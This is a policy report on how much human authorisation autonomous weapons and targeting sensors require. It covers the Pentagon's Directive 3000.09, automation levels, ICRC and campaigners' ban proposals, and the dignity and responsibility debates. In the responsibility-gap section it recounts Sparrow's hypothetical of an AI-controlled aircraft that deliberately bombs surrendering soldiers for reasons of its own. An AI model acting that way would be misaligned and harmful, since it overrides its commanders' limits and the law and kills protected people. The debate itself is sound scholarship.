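# Human authorisation of risky actions by autonomous weapons and military sensors

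## How weapons and sensors decide, and where people come in

An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. An engagement is one use of a weapon against one target or group of targets. Such weapons have existed for decades. The US Navy equipped ships with a gun that fires at incoming missiles by itself around 1980, and Israel has had a drone that attacks radars since the early 1990s. This report also covers military sensors, because a camera or radar that labels objects for a commander influences what the commander attacks. States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, without agreeing on a definition. Much of the dispute concerns human authorisation, meaning which decisions in an attack a person has to make and which a machine may make alone.

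### The steps of an attack

Soldiers and analysts use the term "kill chain" for the sequence of steps from noticing an object to destroying it. In a drone strike on a tank, for example, a reconnaissance drone first detects a warm, moving object at the edge of a wood. An analyst or a recognition program identifies it as an enemy tank. The unit tracks it as it moves and selects it, out of everything in view, as the target. A commander then decides whether to attack, weighing the orders in force and any civilians nearby. If the commander approves, an attack drone flies in and detonates. Afterwards the unit assesses the damage and decides whether to strike again.

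People still do much of this work in a typical Ukrainian or Russian mission, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. One person pilots the drone, another watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer prepares the explosive and a commander makes the decision, so a single small drone can occupy three to six people. But software is now used in most of the steps. Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management system, helps with detection and tracking by merging feeds from drones, satellites and acoustic detectors with reports that civilians submit by chatbot. Automatic target recognition is routine at the Ukrainian front.

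Some drones guide themselves on the final approach because jamming, terrain or distance can cut the radio link, and a drone that depends on its pilot then crashes or drifts off course. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis in Just Security, describes how this worked in Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian quadcopter raid on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025. Operators picked the final target groups on their screens, but the drones could correct their flight after losing the signal and use onboard vision to identify and prioritise targets. Armed forces reserve the decision to attack for a person more often than any other step, but they do so largely by policy, since some weapons already in service can attack without a human decision.

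### In, on and out of the loop

The most common terms for the human role come from picturing the steps as a loop. A human is in the loop when the system cannot act until a person approves the action. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is out of the loop when nobody can approve or stop the action once the system is running.

The practical difference between "in" and "on" the loop is that when an operator is distracted, overloaded or unsure and does nothing, a weapon with the operator in the loop does not fire, while one with the operator on the loop does.

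The United States may be moving some of its targeting from advance human approval of each engagement to human supervision with a veto. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, reported that the Pentagon had approved a new targeting doctrine in April 2026 that gives artificial intelligence (AI) a larger role in designating targets. According to *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a summary by the software company SoftwareSeni, the commander now supervises the machine's recommendations and sometimes has only seconds to veto them. Both accounts rely on a single Bloomberg report and the Pentagon has not released the doctrine, so it is hard to know how far the change goes.

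### The Pentagon's three classes

The definitions that most writers borrow come from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It has three classes:

- A semi-autonomous weapon system is one meant to engage only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.
- An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
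- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous one whose operator can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

A weapon's class helps determine whether it needs approval from senior officials. The software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and guide the munition, as long as the operator chooses the target. A "specific target group" means a discrete set, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, and not a whole type of tank. The directive does not cover mines, cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or munitions that an operator guides by hand.

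The two vocabularies match only loosely. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, equates semi-autonomous with "in the loop", operator-supervised with "on the loop" and autonomous with "out of the loop". One mismatch is that the directive treats operator-supervised weapons as a subset of autonomous weapons, so calling a weapon autonomous leaves open whether anyone can stop it.

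Homing missiles also fit the scheme badly. The Congressional Research Service places "fire and forget" missiles under "in the loop". A person does approve the launch, but with many of these missiles nobody can correct the missile afterwards. Some lock on to a target only after launch, and the directive counts these as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximise the chance that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. If a fishing boat has drifted into view by then, whether the missile hits it depends on the seeker.

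Group targets raise a different difficulty. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The attack began as semi-autonomous because the commander selected the formation. But if the drones now search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to it, software is making the choice that the semi-autonomous class reserves for a person. The directive has no rule for how long or over what distance a selection remains valid.

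The same hardware can also fall into different categories depending on its settings. Anduril, an American arms company, markets its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", and the drone can carry out the whole mission by itself. In 2023 the company's chief executive described a stricter practice, in which the operator makes the final decision on each target. Analysts have similarly disagreed about the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya. A 2021 UN report led some to call it fully autonomous, but its manufacturer maintains that a human operator carries out its precision strikes. Inspecting the drone could show what it can do, but not how its users had set it at the time.

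The directive does not require a person to approve every shot for any of the three classes. For all of them, it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service takes this to mean broad involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why a force uses the weapon, not manual control of it. Liang (2026) observed in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. The Senate committee's draft would add concrete features, including a way to stop the system and a record of the data behind each target selection. Separately, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) of 5 June. No replacement appears to be public as of December 2026.

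### Levels and stages of automation

Long before the loop terms reached the weapons debate, engineers had a finer scale for describing control. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied people who steer underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and defined ten levels of sharing work between person and computer. The levels run roughly as follows, in the wording that later became standard.

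| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
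| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program so determines |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, disregarding the person |

A human in the loop corresponds to levels 1 to 5, and a human on the loop to level 6. Level 7 does not fit neatly into either "on the loop" or "out of the loop", because an operator who learns of the first shot may still be able to prevent the second.

A single number for a machine's level of automation leaves out a good deal, because the machine may do nearly all of one task and none of the next. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can set the level of automation separately for each stage. The three researchers also warned that automation changes people's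 work rather than simply reducing it.

Patriot, the American ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, is automated to different degrees at different stages. Acquisition is almost wholly automatic, since the radar searches the sky and follows what it finds with no one pointing it. In the analysis stage, the computer uses each track's speed, height and path to classify it as, for instance, an aircraft or a ballistic missile. The crew sees this classification as a symbol on a screen and can then overrule it. The choice of action has two modes. In semi-automatic mode (level 5), the computer recommends an engagement and an operator must approve it. In automatic mode (level 6), the system launches unless an operator intervenes. Radar and computers guide the interceptor after launch.

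Switching between the modes changes only one of the four stages, by one level on the ten-step scale, but it reverses what happens when the operator hesitates. The stages also show that in both modes the operator judges a picture that the computer has already interpreted. An operator can approve an attack at level 5 and still hit a friendly jet because the computer has labelled it a "ballistic missile".

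### What existing weapons leave to a person

Phalanx, the US Navy's last defence against missiles that get close to a ship, automates the most steps. It is a rapid-firing gun with its own radars, and in automatic mode it can search, detect, evaluate, track, fire and check whether it has destroyed the target. Sailors choose when to switch that mode on, and they can order it to hold fire. They may have a few seconds to give that order when a missile is approaching.

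Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, covers a far larger area and more kinds of target. Its crew can require approval for each launch or write rules in advance about which tracks to engage, based on features such as speed, height and direction. In the most automatic setting, the ship fires at any track that fits the rules unless someone stops it. People then exercise much of their judgement when they write the rules, hours or days before any target appears. Patriot's crew choose the mode and then either approve launches or watch for any they need to stop. Crews of both systems have shot down aircraft by mistake.

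With a homing munition, the operator chooses the target and the moment of launch, and the seeker guides the munition to the target. Users of a radar-hunting loitering munition such as the Israeli Harpy choose an area and a time, but not the particular radar to attack. The drone circles until it receives signals that match its target profile (the pattern of sensor readings that a weapon treats as a target), then dives on the source. Just Security therefore considers the Harpy arguably autonomous by the Pentagon's definition, even though the technology is more than thirty years old.

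Experts disagree about whether newer weapons are autonomous, partly because they apply different tests. Ukrainian intelligence described Russia's V2U drone, which appeared in February 2025, as autonomous, with onboard AI that reportedly finds, selects and attacks targets without an operator. The CSIS paper says Russia has "come closest" to full autonomy aboard a drone and nobody has achieved it, but later says Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". The paper's stricter standard requires a machine to plan its own route, navigate without satellite signals and choose how to strike. The Pentagon's definition requires only that a weapon select and engage targets on its own, so a simple weapon with a narrow target profile can meet it.

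### Sensors that only label and rank

Some sensors trigger weapons directly. Ross Coffman, a retired American general, told the website Task & Purpose that other countries were developing weapons that detect movement and shoot automatically. More commonly, the sensor's software produces a list for a person to act on. Directive 3000.09 does not cover such systems if they are unarmed.

Software that picks out possible targets from sensor images can shape an attack as much as the weapon does. Suppose a program scans images of 1,000 vehicles and marks 50 as military. A commander who checks those 50 carefully may notice that one is a civilian lorry, but will not see a missile launcher that the program missed among the other 950. If there is time to strike only ten vehicles, the order of the list will largely determine which ten.

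The US military already uses such tools widely. Every US regional command uses the Maven Smart System, which displays data from many sensors on a digital map, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, with AI tools sorting the data. That averages one target every 86 seconds, but it does not show how long people spent on each one, because planners had probably prepared many of them beforehand and several teams can work at once.

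Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI was "not making lethal decisions", the Oregon television station KTVZ reported. That may be accurate about the approval step even if software handles the earlier steps. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, warns that when people and machines work at such different speeds, the technology may end up driving human decisions. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 also warned that human approval may not be enough to secure control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

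CSIS's remedy is to widen the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that commands munitions, if it can select and engage targets without an operator. That definition would still exclude a program that only ranks targets for a person to approve. CSIS then claims a much wider scope, covering any software agent whose actions can lead to a kill. This would include the ranking program and perhaps much of the software in a modern headquarters. Neither version specifies how closely the person has to check the ranked list.

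### Where the views divide

The main positions differ on who should decide. Some people want a human to decide before any force is used against a person. Others would accept a commander setting the targets, area and duration in advance, then letting the weapon work within those limits. Others would let machines act without approval when waiting for it would lead to deaths or lose the fight.

They also disagree about how certain a system must be before it acts. Before a system may act alone, somebody has to set an authorisation threshold, which is the level of certainty or expected harm at which it acts, asks for approval, or passes the decision to a higher rank. Directive 3000.09 makes a Pentagon under secretary responsible for setting minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but it contains no figures.

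Under the directive, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must either end the engagement or get further input from an operator. Input requires a working link, and the failure is often the loss of that link, which leaves ending the engagement as the only permitted course. This may do little harm when a drone is looking for a tank, but a ship could be lost if its defences stop engaging an incoming missile.

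## The case for requiring a human decision before force is used against people

Supporters agree that software should not choose which people to kill, but differ on how far the rule should reach. Some want a person to decide on every attack, whatever the target. Others would ban weapons that attack people based on sensor readings, but allow restricted use of autonomous weapons against some objects.

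The older of the two demands is for a human decision on every attack. Human Rights Watch (2012) called for a treaty to ban fully autonomous weapons outright. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups that Human Rights Watch co-founded, asked states in Geneva to ban weapons that lack meaningful human control "over individual attacks" (Human Rights Watch, 2018). *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes a strict version from the lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell and the philosopher Peter Asaro, who hold that an operator must take a "near-time decision" to start each attack. Approving a type of target in the morning would not meet that standard for a strike in the afternoon. Taken literally, the standard would also rule out the automatic mode of the Phalanx gun, even against incoming missiles, which carry no people.

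Most campaigners now ask for a partial ban. Stop Killer Robots' *Our policies* proposes banning weapons that do not allow meaningful human control, such as those whose area of operation or running time nobody can limit. It would also ban every system that uses sensors to target humans, "even when used with human control". Other autonomous weapons would remain legal but regulated. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) proposes the same structure. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, also wants a partial ban. According to Al-Monitor (2026), ICRC official Laurent Gisel stressed that the organisation was not seeking to prohibit all autonomous weapons.

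The two demands have nearly the same effect on attacks aimed at people. Under either, a soldier may still shoot another soldier, and a drone pilot may still select a person on a screen as a target, but no weapon may search for people and attack them by itself. The main disagreement is over attacks on tanks, ships and missiles.

### The Red Cross proposals

The most specific version is in the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which it issued in August. The ICRC accepted the Geneva draft text as a good enough basis for negotiating a treaty, but asked for two additions:

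- A ban on developing or using weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents a person.
- A rule limiting all other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships.

Earlier versions of the Geneva text contained the second rule. Neither rule is law, and a review conference in November 2026 did not agree on a clear mandate to negotiate, according to the ICRC (2026).

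These additions belong to a longer list in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). The ICRC would also ban weapons whose effects their users cannot understand, predict and explain. It would limit the area, duration and number of engagements for other autonomous weapons, and allow their use only where no civilians are present. Where feasible, an operator should be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off; otherwise, the weapon must destroy or disable itself. The list does not require a person to approve each shot.

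The ICRC bases its first proposal partly on the history of landmines, which it regards as rudimentary autonomous weapons. In 1996 states agreed to fence and monitor minefields and to limit how long mines stay active. A large majority decided that this was not enough for mines set off by people, and banned those in 1997. Anti-vehicle mines remain legal. The ICRC also notes that bans on certain exploding bullets and on blinding lasers worked especially well because armies had not yet fielded them. It is less clear that states would accept a ban here. The ICRC itself says that military powers have been reluctant to give up anti-personnel mines before their rivals do, and an army short of infantry may value an anti-personnel drone far more than a blinding laser.

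### Why a tank differs from a bus

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from military targets, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. An object is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A tank normally meets this test because of what it is, while a bus meets it only when serving a military purpose, such as carrying troops.

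The difference matters because it affects when the commander makes the legal judgement. Someone who fires an ordinary missile at a bus can check who is using the bus just before launch, but someone who activates an autonomous weapon has to judge in advance every strike it might make, across its whole area and running time. Suppose a commander sends out a loitering munition at noon to attack a type of bus that the enemy is using to move soldiers. By two o'clock the soldiers on one bus have got off and a family has got on. The bus still has the same shape and heat signature, so the munition attacks it.

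The ICRC therefore wants to limit targets to objects whose legal status is likely to stay the same between activation and strike. That excludes a hotel temporarily housing troops, or a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. Objects that are military by nature are also easier to recognise. A submarine's sonar signature differs from a merchant ship's, but a utility truck full of soldiers looks much like one full of fleeing civilians.

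Whether a person may lawfully be attacked depends on what they are doing and can change quickly. A soldier gains protection within seconds by surrendering or being badly wounded, and a civilian loses it while taking a direct part in the fighting. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The thief remains protected if the motive is personal gain but becomes a lawful target if the aim is to help the enemy, even though the two thefts could look identical on camera.

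The ICRC claims only that limiting targets to tanks lowers the risk. Some risk remains because a crew can climb out to surrender beside a tank that still matches the target profile.

### Recognising surrender and wounds

It is illegal to attack someone who is surrendering or who is defenceless because of wounds, but there is no agreed way to surrender. Belgium and France treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. A soldier laying down a rifle and raising both hands may produce sensor readings similar to those of a soldier about to shoulder a rifle and fire. A wounded soldier may lie still, gesture incoherently or move towards the enemy to get medical help.

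An army that released large numbers of weapons unable to recognise these signs might leave no survivors. The ICRC thinks this could break the rule against denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that nobody will be left alive. Using such weapons only in areas without civilians would not protect soldiers who surrender there. Stop Killer Robots' *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans* (2021) adds that civilians would then have to keep away, although the law makes the attacker responsible for protecting them.

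An obvious objection is that people also shoot the wrong people. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) gives an example from his time as a US Army Ranger in Afghanistan. In August 2009 his platoon was twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in, so he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

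Ramos still wants people to make the decision in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. He argues that soldiers can infer intent from context, while software only compares pixels with learned patterns. He accepts that software might have helped him by flagging contradictions in his information. He also thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where the surroundings are less cluttered.

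His reply is reasonable but does not settle the matter, because he had plenty of context and still got it wrong. Whether machines are worse than soldiers at recognising surrender is an empirical question, but the ICRC answers it with legal reasoning and hypothetical cases rather than measured error rates. Its argument would weaken if a system proved more reliable than exhausted soldiers.

A more durable reply is that a faulty target profile can cause the same mistake in every drone that uses it, whereas a soldier who misreads a gesture makes one mistake. Average accuracy can also hide errors that fall mostly on one group. Human Rights Watch cites a study of three commercial programs that guessed people's gender from their faces. The error rate for light-skinned men never exceeded 0.8%, but for darker-skinned women it was above 34% in two of the programs. Those programs are old and did not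 select targets, but an army that checked only the overall error rate could miss a similar flaw.

### The moral wrong of death by sensor match

Some opponents of autonomous weapons would object even if the machines made no mistakes. Human Rights Watch argues that killing someone without taking account of that person's worth violates human dignity. Only someone who understands the value of a life and what its loss means can do this. An autonomous weapon only compares heat, weight or movement with a profile engineers wrote earlier. Christof Heyns, the late UN expert on unlawful killings, held that a human being must make the decision to use lethal force and bear the moral burden of each death. The argument applies to enemy soldiers as well as civilians.

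Human Rights Watch also argues that compassion makes many soldiers reluctant to kill, and that machines lack this restraint. This claim is about outcomes, so evidence could count against it. Soldiers also kill out of fear and anger, and Human Rights Watch accepts that machines feel neither.

Killing by humans often falls short of the standard too. Soldiers kill out of hatred or by mistake, and an artillery officer may shell a map square without thinking about the individuals in it. Human Rights Watch replies that people respect the rights of others every day and can understand the consequences when they fail to, while machines can do neither. This shows that a human decision makes moral consideration possible, but not that it takes place. A defender of the dignity argument could add that the artillery officer at least chose to attack whoever was in that place at that time, whereas with a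 sensor-triggered weapon, nobody may have made even that choice. This difference is real, but smaller than the language of dignity suggests.

The argument can also require accepting more civilian deaths. Suppose strikes approved by people would kill ten civilians by mistake in some campaign, and autonomous strikes would kill five. Someone who puts dignity first would still have to prefer human approval. Human Rights Watch considers error-free weapons extremely unlikely, but it says the dignity objection would apply to them as well. Anyone who thinks the number of deaths matters more than how the decision was made will reject the argument.

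The dignity argument also fits awkwardly with a ban that covers only weapons aimed at people. Stop Killer Robots would not necessarily ban a weapon that attacks occupied vehicles, because the weapon's target profile represents the vehicle rather than the people inside. But a tank's crew would still die because of a sensor match. The dignity argument on its own seems to require a human decision before an attack on a tank too, although the legal argument about stable targets can justify treating tanks differently.

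### The gap in responsibility

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and has reasons of its own, such as the cost of guarding prisoners. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asks whom a court should try instead, and finds a problem with each candidate:

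- The programmers built a system that learns from experience, so they could not predict what it would do.
- The commander ordered its use but did not control its choice. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, quotes Sparrow's conclusion that blaming the officer means holding someone responsible for actions "over which they had no control".
- The machine cannot be held responsible because nobody can punish it.

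Sparrow thinks that a just war requires someone to be answerable for each death. He argues that we owe this to our enemies as a minimum of respect, that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why, and that prosecuting war crimes would otherwise become pointless. He concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unethical. Human Rights Watch (2015) similarly concluded that, under criminal law, commanders and operators would escape direct liability unless they intended to misuse the weapon, and that programmers and manufacturers might not have foreseen what it would do.

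People who commit war crimes often escape punishment as well. Sparrow accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons for which this is typically the case. When a person makes the decision, there is at least someone to question and, if necessary, try. Ramos recalls telling his commander immediately that the decision and the responsibility were his.

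Schieman argues in *The Soldier's Share* that there is no responsibility gap, because our existing moral understanding of war is enough to assign blame for any wrongful killing by an autonomous weapon. This seems right for reckless use. A commander who releases a weapon without being able to predict its effects is at fault for releasing it, and the ICRC considers such a release an indiscriminate attack under existing law. The case is harder when a careful commander uses a well-tested weapon and it still kills people who are surrendering. It is unclear whether that would be a crime for which nobody is responsible or an accident, like a shell that falls short.

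Sparrow's argument also applies to fewer weapons than its title suggests. He says that "fire and forget" weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons, so his argument would seem not to cover a radar-hunting drone such as the Harpy. But he criticises anti-personnel mines because nobody takes responsibility for deciding whom they kill. That criticism would extend to other simple weapons that their victims set off.

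Adding a human approver does not necessarily close the responsibility gap. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) describes a "moral crumple zone", in which the operator nearest the machine takes the blame for failures caused by the wider system. This is most likely when approval is a formality. Sparrow expected human approval to work only for a time, because the increasing speed of battle would push armies to hand that decision to machines too.

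### What counts as meaningful human control

Campaigners adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" to rule out this kind of token approval. Article 36, a British campaign group, applied it to when, where and how people use weapons, what or whom they use them against, and the effects. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven pointed out that nobody had a detailed theory of what the phrase meant. They observed that being in the loop is not enough, since a person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on controls very little.

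Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions for machines, adapted from a theory of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people control an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own.

The first condition, called tracking, is that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. Suppose a commander wants to destroy enemy radars, but not one beside a hospital. A drone that dives on any matching signal fails this condition if it might find a radar beside a hospital. It could meet the condition if the commander confined it to an area with no hospitals.

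The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and be in a position to take moral responsibility for it. If an engineer knows that the drone confuses weather radars with military ones, but the commander responsible for launching it does not, the condition is not met unless someone else has both the knowledge and the responsibility.

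Bad human decisions are a problem for this account too, because a weapon could respond perfectly to a commander who wants no prisoners taken. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) discusses requiring the system to respond to the reasons people ought to act on, not just the ones that happen to move them. This excludes such a commander, but somebody then has to decide which reasons count. Another criticism comes from the military side. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) calls it paradoxical to acquire autonomous systems and then limit what they can do to keep them under human control.

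Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack. For attacks on objects, a commander who understands a weapon and sets tight limits on its use might satisfy both conditions without approving any individual shot. Stop Killer Robots wants to ban weapons that target people even when those weapons are under meaningful human control, so the case for that ban has to depend on the arguments about surrender and dignity.

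## The case for letting commanders set limits in advance

Defenders of advance limits agree that a human has to judge whether an attack is lawful and worthwhile, but think the human can do so before launching the weapon. A commander who sends out a loitering munition can choose the type of target, the area, the running time and the number of attacks. If those limits are tight enough, the weapon can only make attacks that the commander has already considered and accepted.

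One argument for this view is that a commander often has more time to think than the operator approving a strike. The commander can consult a lawyer, study recent images and find out which roads civilians use, while the operator may have only a few seconds and a narrow camera view. Limits set in advance also continue to apply when the enemy jams the radio link.

The four limits reduce risk in different ways. Suppose 30 civilian lorries an hour cross a search area, and the munition mistakes one lorry in 1,000 for a tank. The expected number of mistakes in a one-hour mission is 30 × 0.001, or 0.03. If the commander doubles the area, which doubles the traffic, and extends the search to four hours, the expected number rises to 0.24. A munition with a single warhead can make at most one wrong attack, however long it flies. Choosing a target type that looks unlike a lorry lowers the one-in-1,000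 error rate.

The limits help less when a target's status changes after launch, such as when a bus drops off soldiers and picks up a family. A commander who lets a weapon search for four hours has to predict what will happen on the ground during that time. The case for setting limits in advance is therefore most convincing for short missions in places where little changes.

### Directive 3000.09 as a procedure

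The Department of Defense built its directive on the idea that people can exercise judgement at several points before an attack. Its approval procedure applies to a weapon's design and intended use, not to individual missions. A flow chart takes officials through four questions about any weapon that they propose to develop or field:

1. Has a senior review already approved this weapon, or one not substantially different, or will forces use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon?
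2. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that attacks materiel (roughly, equipment) to defend crewed platforms or staffed installations against attacks that leave little time or come in overwhelming numbers?
3. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that attacks materiel to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels?
4. Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel?

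A weapon goes to senior review only if the answer to all four questions is "no"; otherwise it follows the Pentagon's ordinary purchasing rules. Apart from weapons approved earlier, four categories are exempt from senior review: semi-autonomous weapons, the two kinds of supervised defence, and non-lethal force against equipment. Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review, and officials have to document why the exemption applies. A weapon with both a semi-autonomous and an autonomous mode does not qualify as semi-autonomous.

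The directive's exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is looser in one respect than its exemption for defending people. A supervised gun on a crewed ship qualifies only if it intercepts sudden or massed attacks, but a gun that protects a drone boat does not have to meet that condition.

A weapon that goes to senior review needs approval from three officials before formal development and again before fielding. The first approval comes from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The officials examine designs and plans in the first review and look for proof that they work in the second.

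| Subject | What officials verify before development | What officials verify before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows appropriate levels of it | Tests of the weapon, training and doctrine have demonstrated this |
| Time and area | The weapon finishes attacks within the limits its users intend | No separate item, though the general testing rules cover it |
| Bystanders | The targeting logic and plan of use account for risks to them | No separate item, though the legal review bears on it |
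| Reliability | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures | Tests have assessed performance, and engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Safety and security | The design minimises failures and their consequences | The protections are in place, and someone monitors for changes that could cause failures |
| Operators | No separate item | They can understand the controls and have adequate training |
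| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

For weapons that use AI, officials also check in both reviews whether the weapon is consistent with the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. Approval does not automatically cover later versions. A new review is necessary if changes to the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures fall outside what the officials approved. An army that had approval to hunt tanks with a munition in open desert might need another review before using it in a city.

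In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The directive does not define urgent need or specify how long a waiver lasts. As the directive is worded, a waiver covers only the senior review and its checks, so the duties to test the weapon, review its legality and allow for human judgement would still apply.

The procedure sets no maximum area, running time or number of attacks. It leaves those limits to commanders, although they have to use each weapon in line with its testing and approval. Outsiders also have little evidence of how strict the reviews are. DefenseScoop (2023) found that the Pentagon was quiet about them nine months after the procedure's current version took effect. According to Breaking Defense, that version added the flow chart and a working group to help officials through the process, but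 no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

### Three weapons in the flow chart

Suppose the US Navy proposed a new gun that fires by itself at missiles approaching a ship. In automatic mode it would be an autonomous weapon, not a semi-autonomous one. But it would be exempt from senior review because sailors could order it to stop, its targets would be missiles, and it would defend a crewed ship against attacks that leave little time to respond. The answer is less clear if the gun may also fire at piloted aircraft. An aircraft is equipment, but it has a person inside, and the directive does not specify how to treat that case. It refers readers to a Pentagon dictionary for the meaning of "materiel".

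A loitering munition that hunts tanks is semi-autonomous, and so exempt from senior review, if an operator selects one particular formation and the munition attacks only that formation. If it searches a valley for any tank of a certain model, it is autonomous, because the directive says that a type of tank is not a "specific target group". The other exemptions would not apply, because the munition attacks instead of defending and uses explosives. Adding a live video link and a stop button would make it operator-supervised, but it would still need senior review.

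A drone that attacks people is exempt from senior review if an operator selects each person, just as a drone that attacks tanks is exempt if an operator selects each tank. If the drone selects the people itself, no exemption can apply, because every exemption for autonomous weapons covers only materiel targets. A supervised gun that guards a base and fires at intruders is not exempt either, for the same reason. Even a non-lethal device would need senior review if it chose by itself which people to target.

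But the directive does not prohibit any of these weapons. The three officials could approve a drone that searches for people and kills them if they were satisfied with its design, testing and legal review. This is the clearest difference from the ICRC's proposal, which would ban that drone however well it performed. Just Security reads American policy as not currently authorising offensive, fully autonomous weapons. It found no reports of the United States deploying any, and no official statement ruling out deployment.

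### The Geneva draft text

The states meeting in Geneva have worked on a draft that gives advance limits a larger place. They do so in a group of government experts known as the GGE on LAWS, where LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapons systems. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, holds that complying with international law requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Box III, paragraph 7 lists five measures that states should take to ensure it:

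- A. Operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations.
- B. Make sure that those responsible can anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of targets, duration, area and number of engagements.
- C. Prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission limits, for example by learning during the mission.
- D. Make sure that someone can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself.
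- E. Confine it to a defined perimeter and to "military objects".

None of these measures requires a person to approve each attack. Under the definition in the same draft, a weapon still counts as autonomous when a human has set its target parameters, so a state could not escape the rules by arguing that its commander had in effect selected everything that matched the profile.

The draft is more specific about what a commander should limit than US Directive 3000.09, which requires a weapon to stay within the time and area its users intend but does not mention a cap on the number of attacks. The draft is weak in other respects. It introduces the five measures with "should", whereas it plainly prohibits other things, such as weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit. Measure C forbids only "significant" changes without human intervention, a qualification that worried some participants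 at a January 2026 consultation.

If states took measure E literally, the drone that attacks people would fall outside the permitted uses because, unlike the targets of the ship's gun and the tank-hunting munition, a soldier is not a military object. States probably did not mean this. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that some participants in the January consultation asked for an explicit ban on weapons that target people. They would have had less reason to ask if they thought measure E already contained one.

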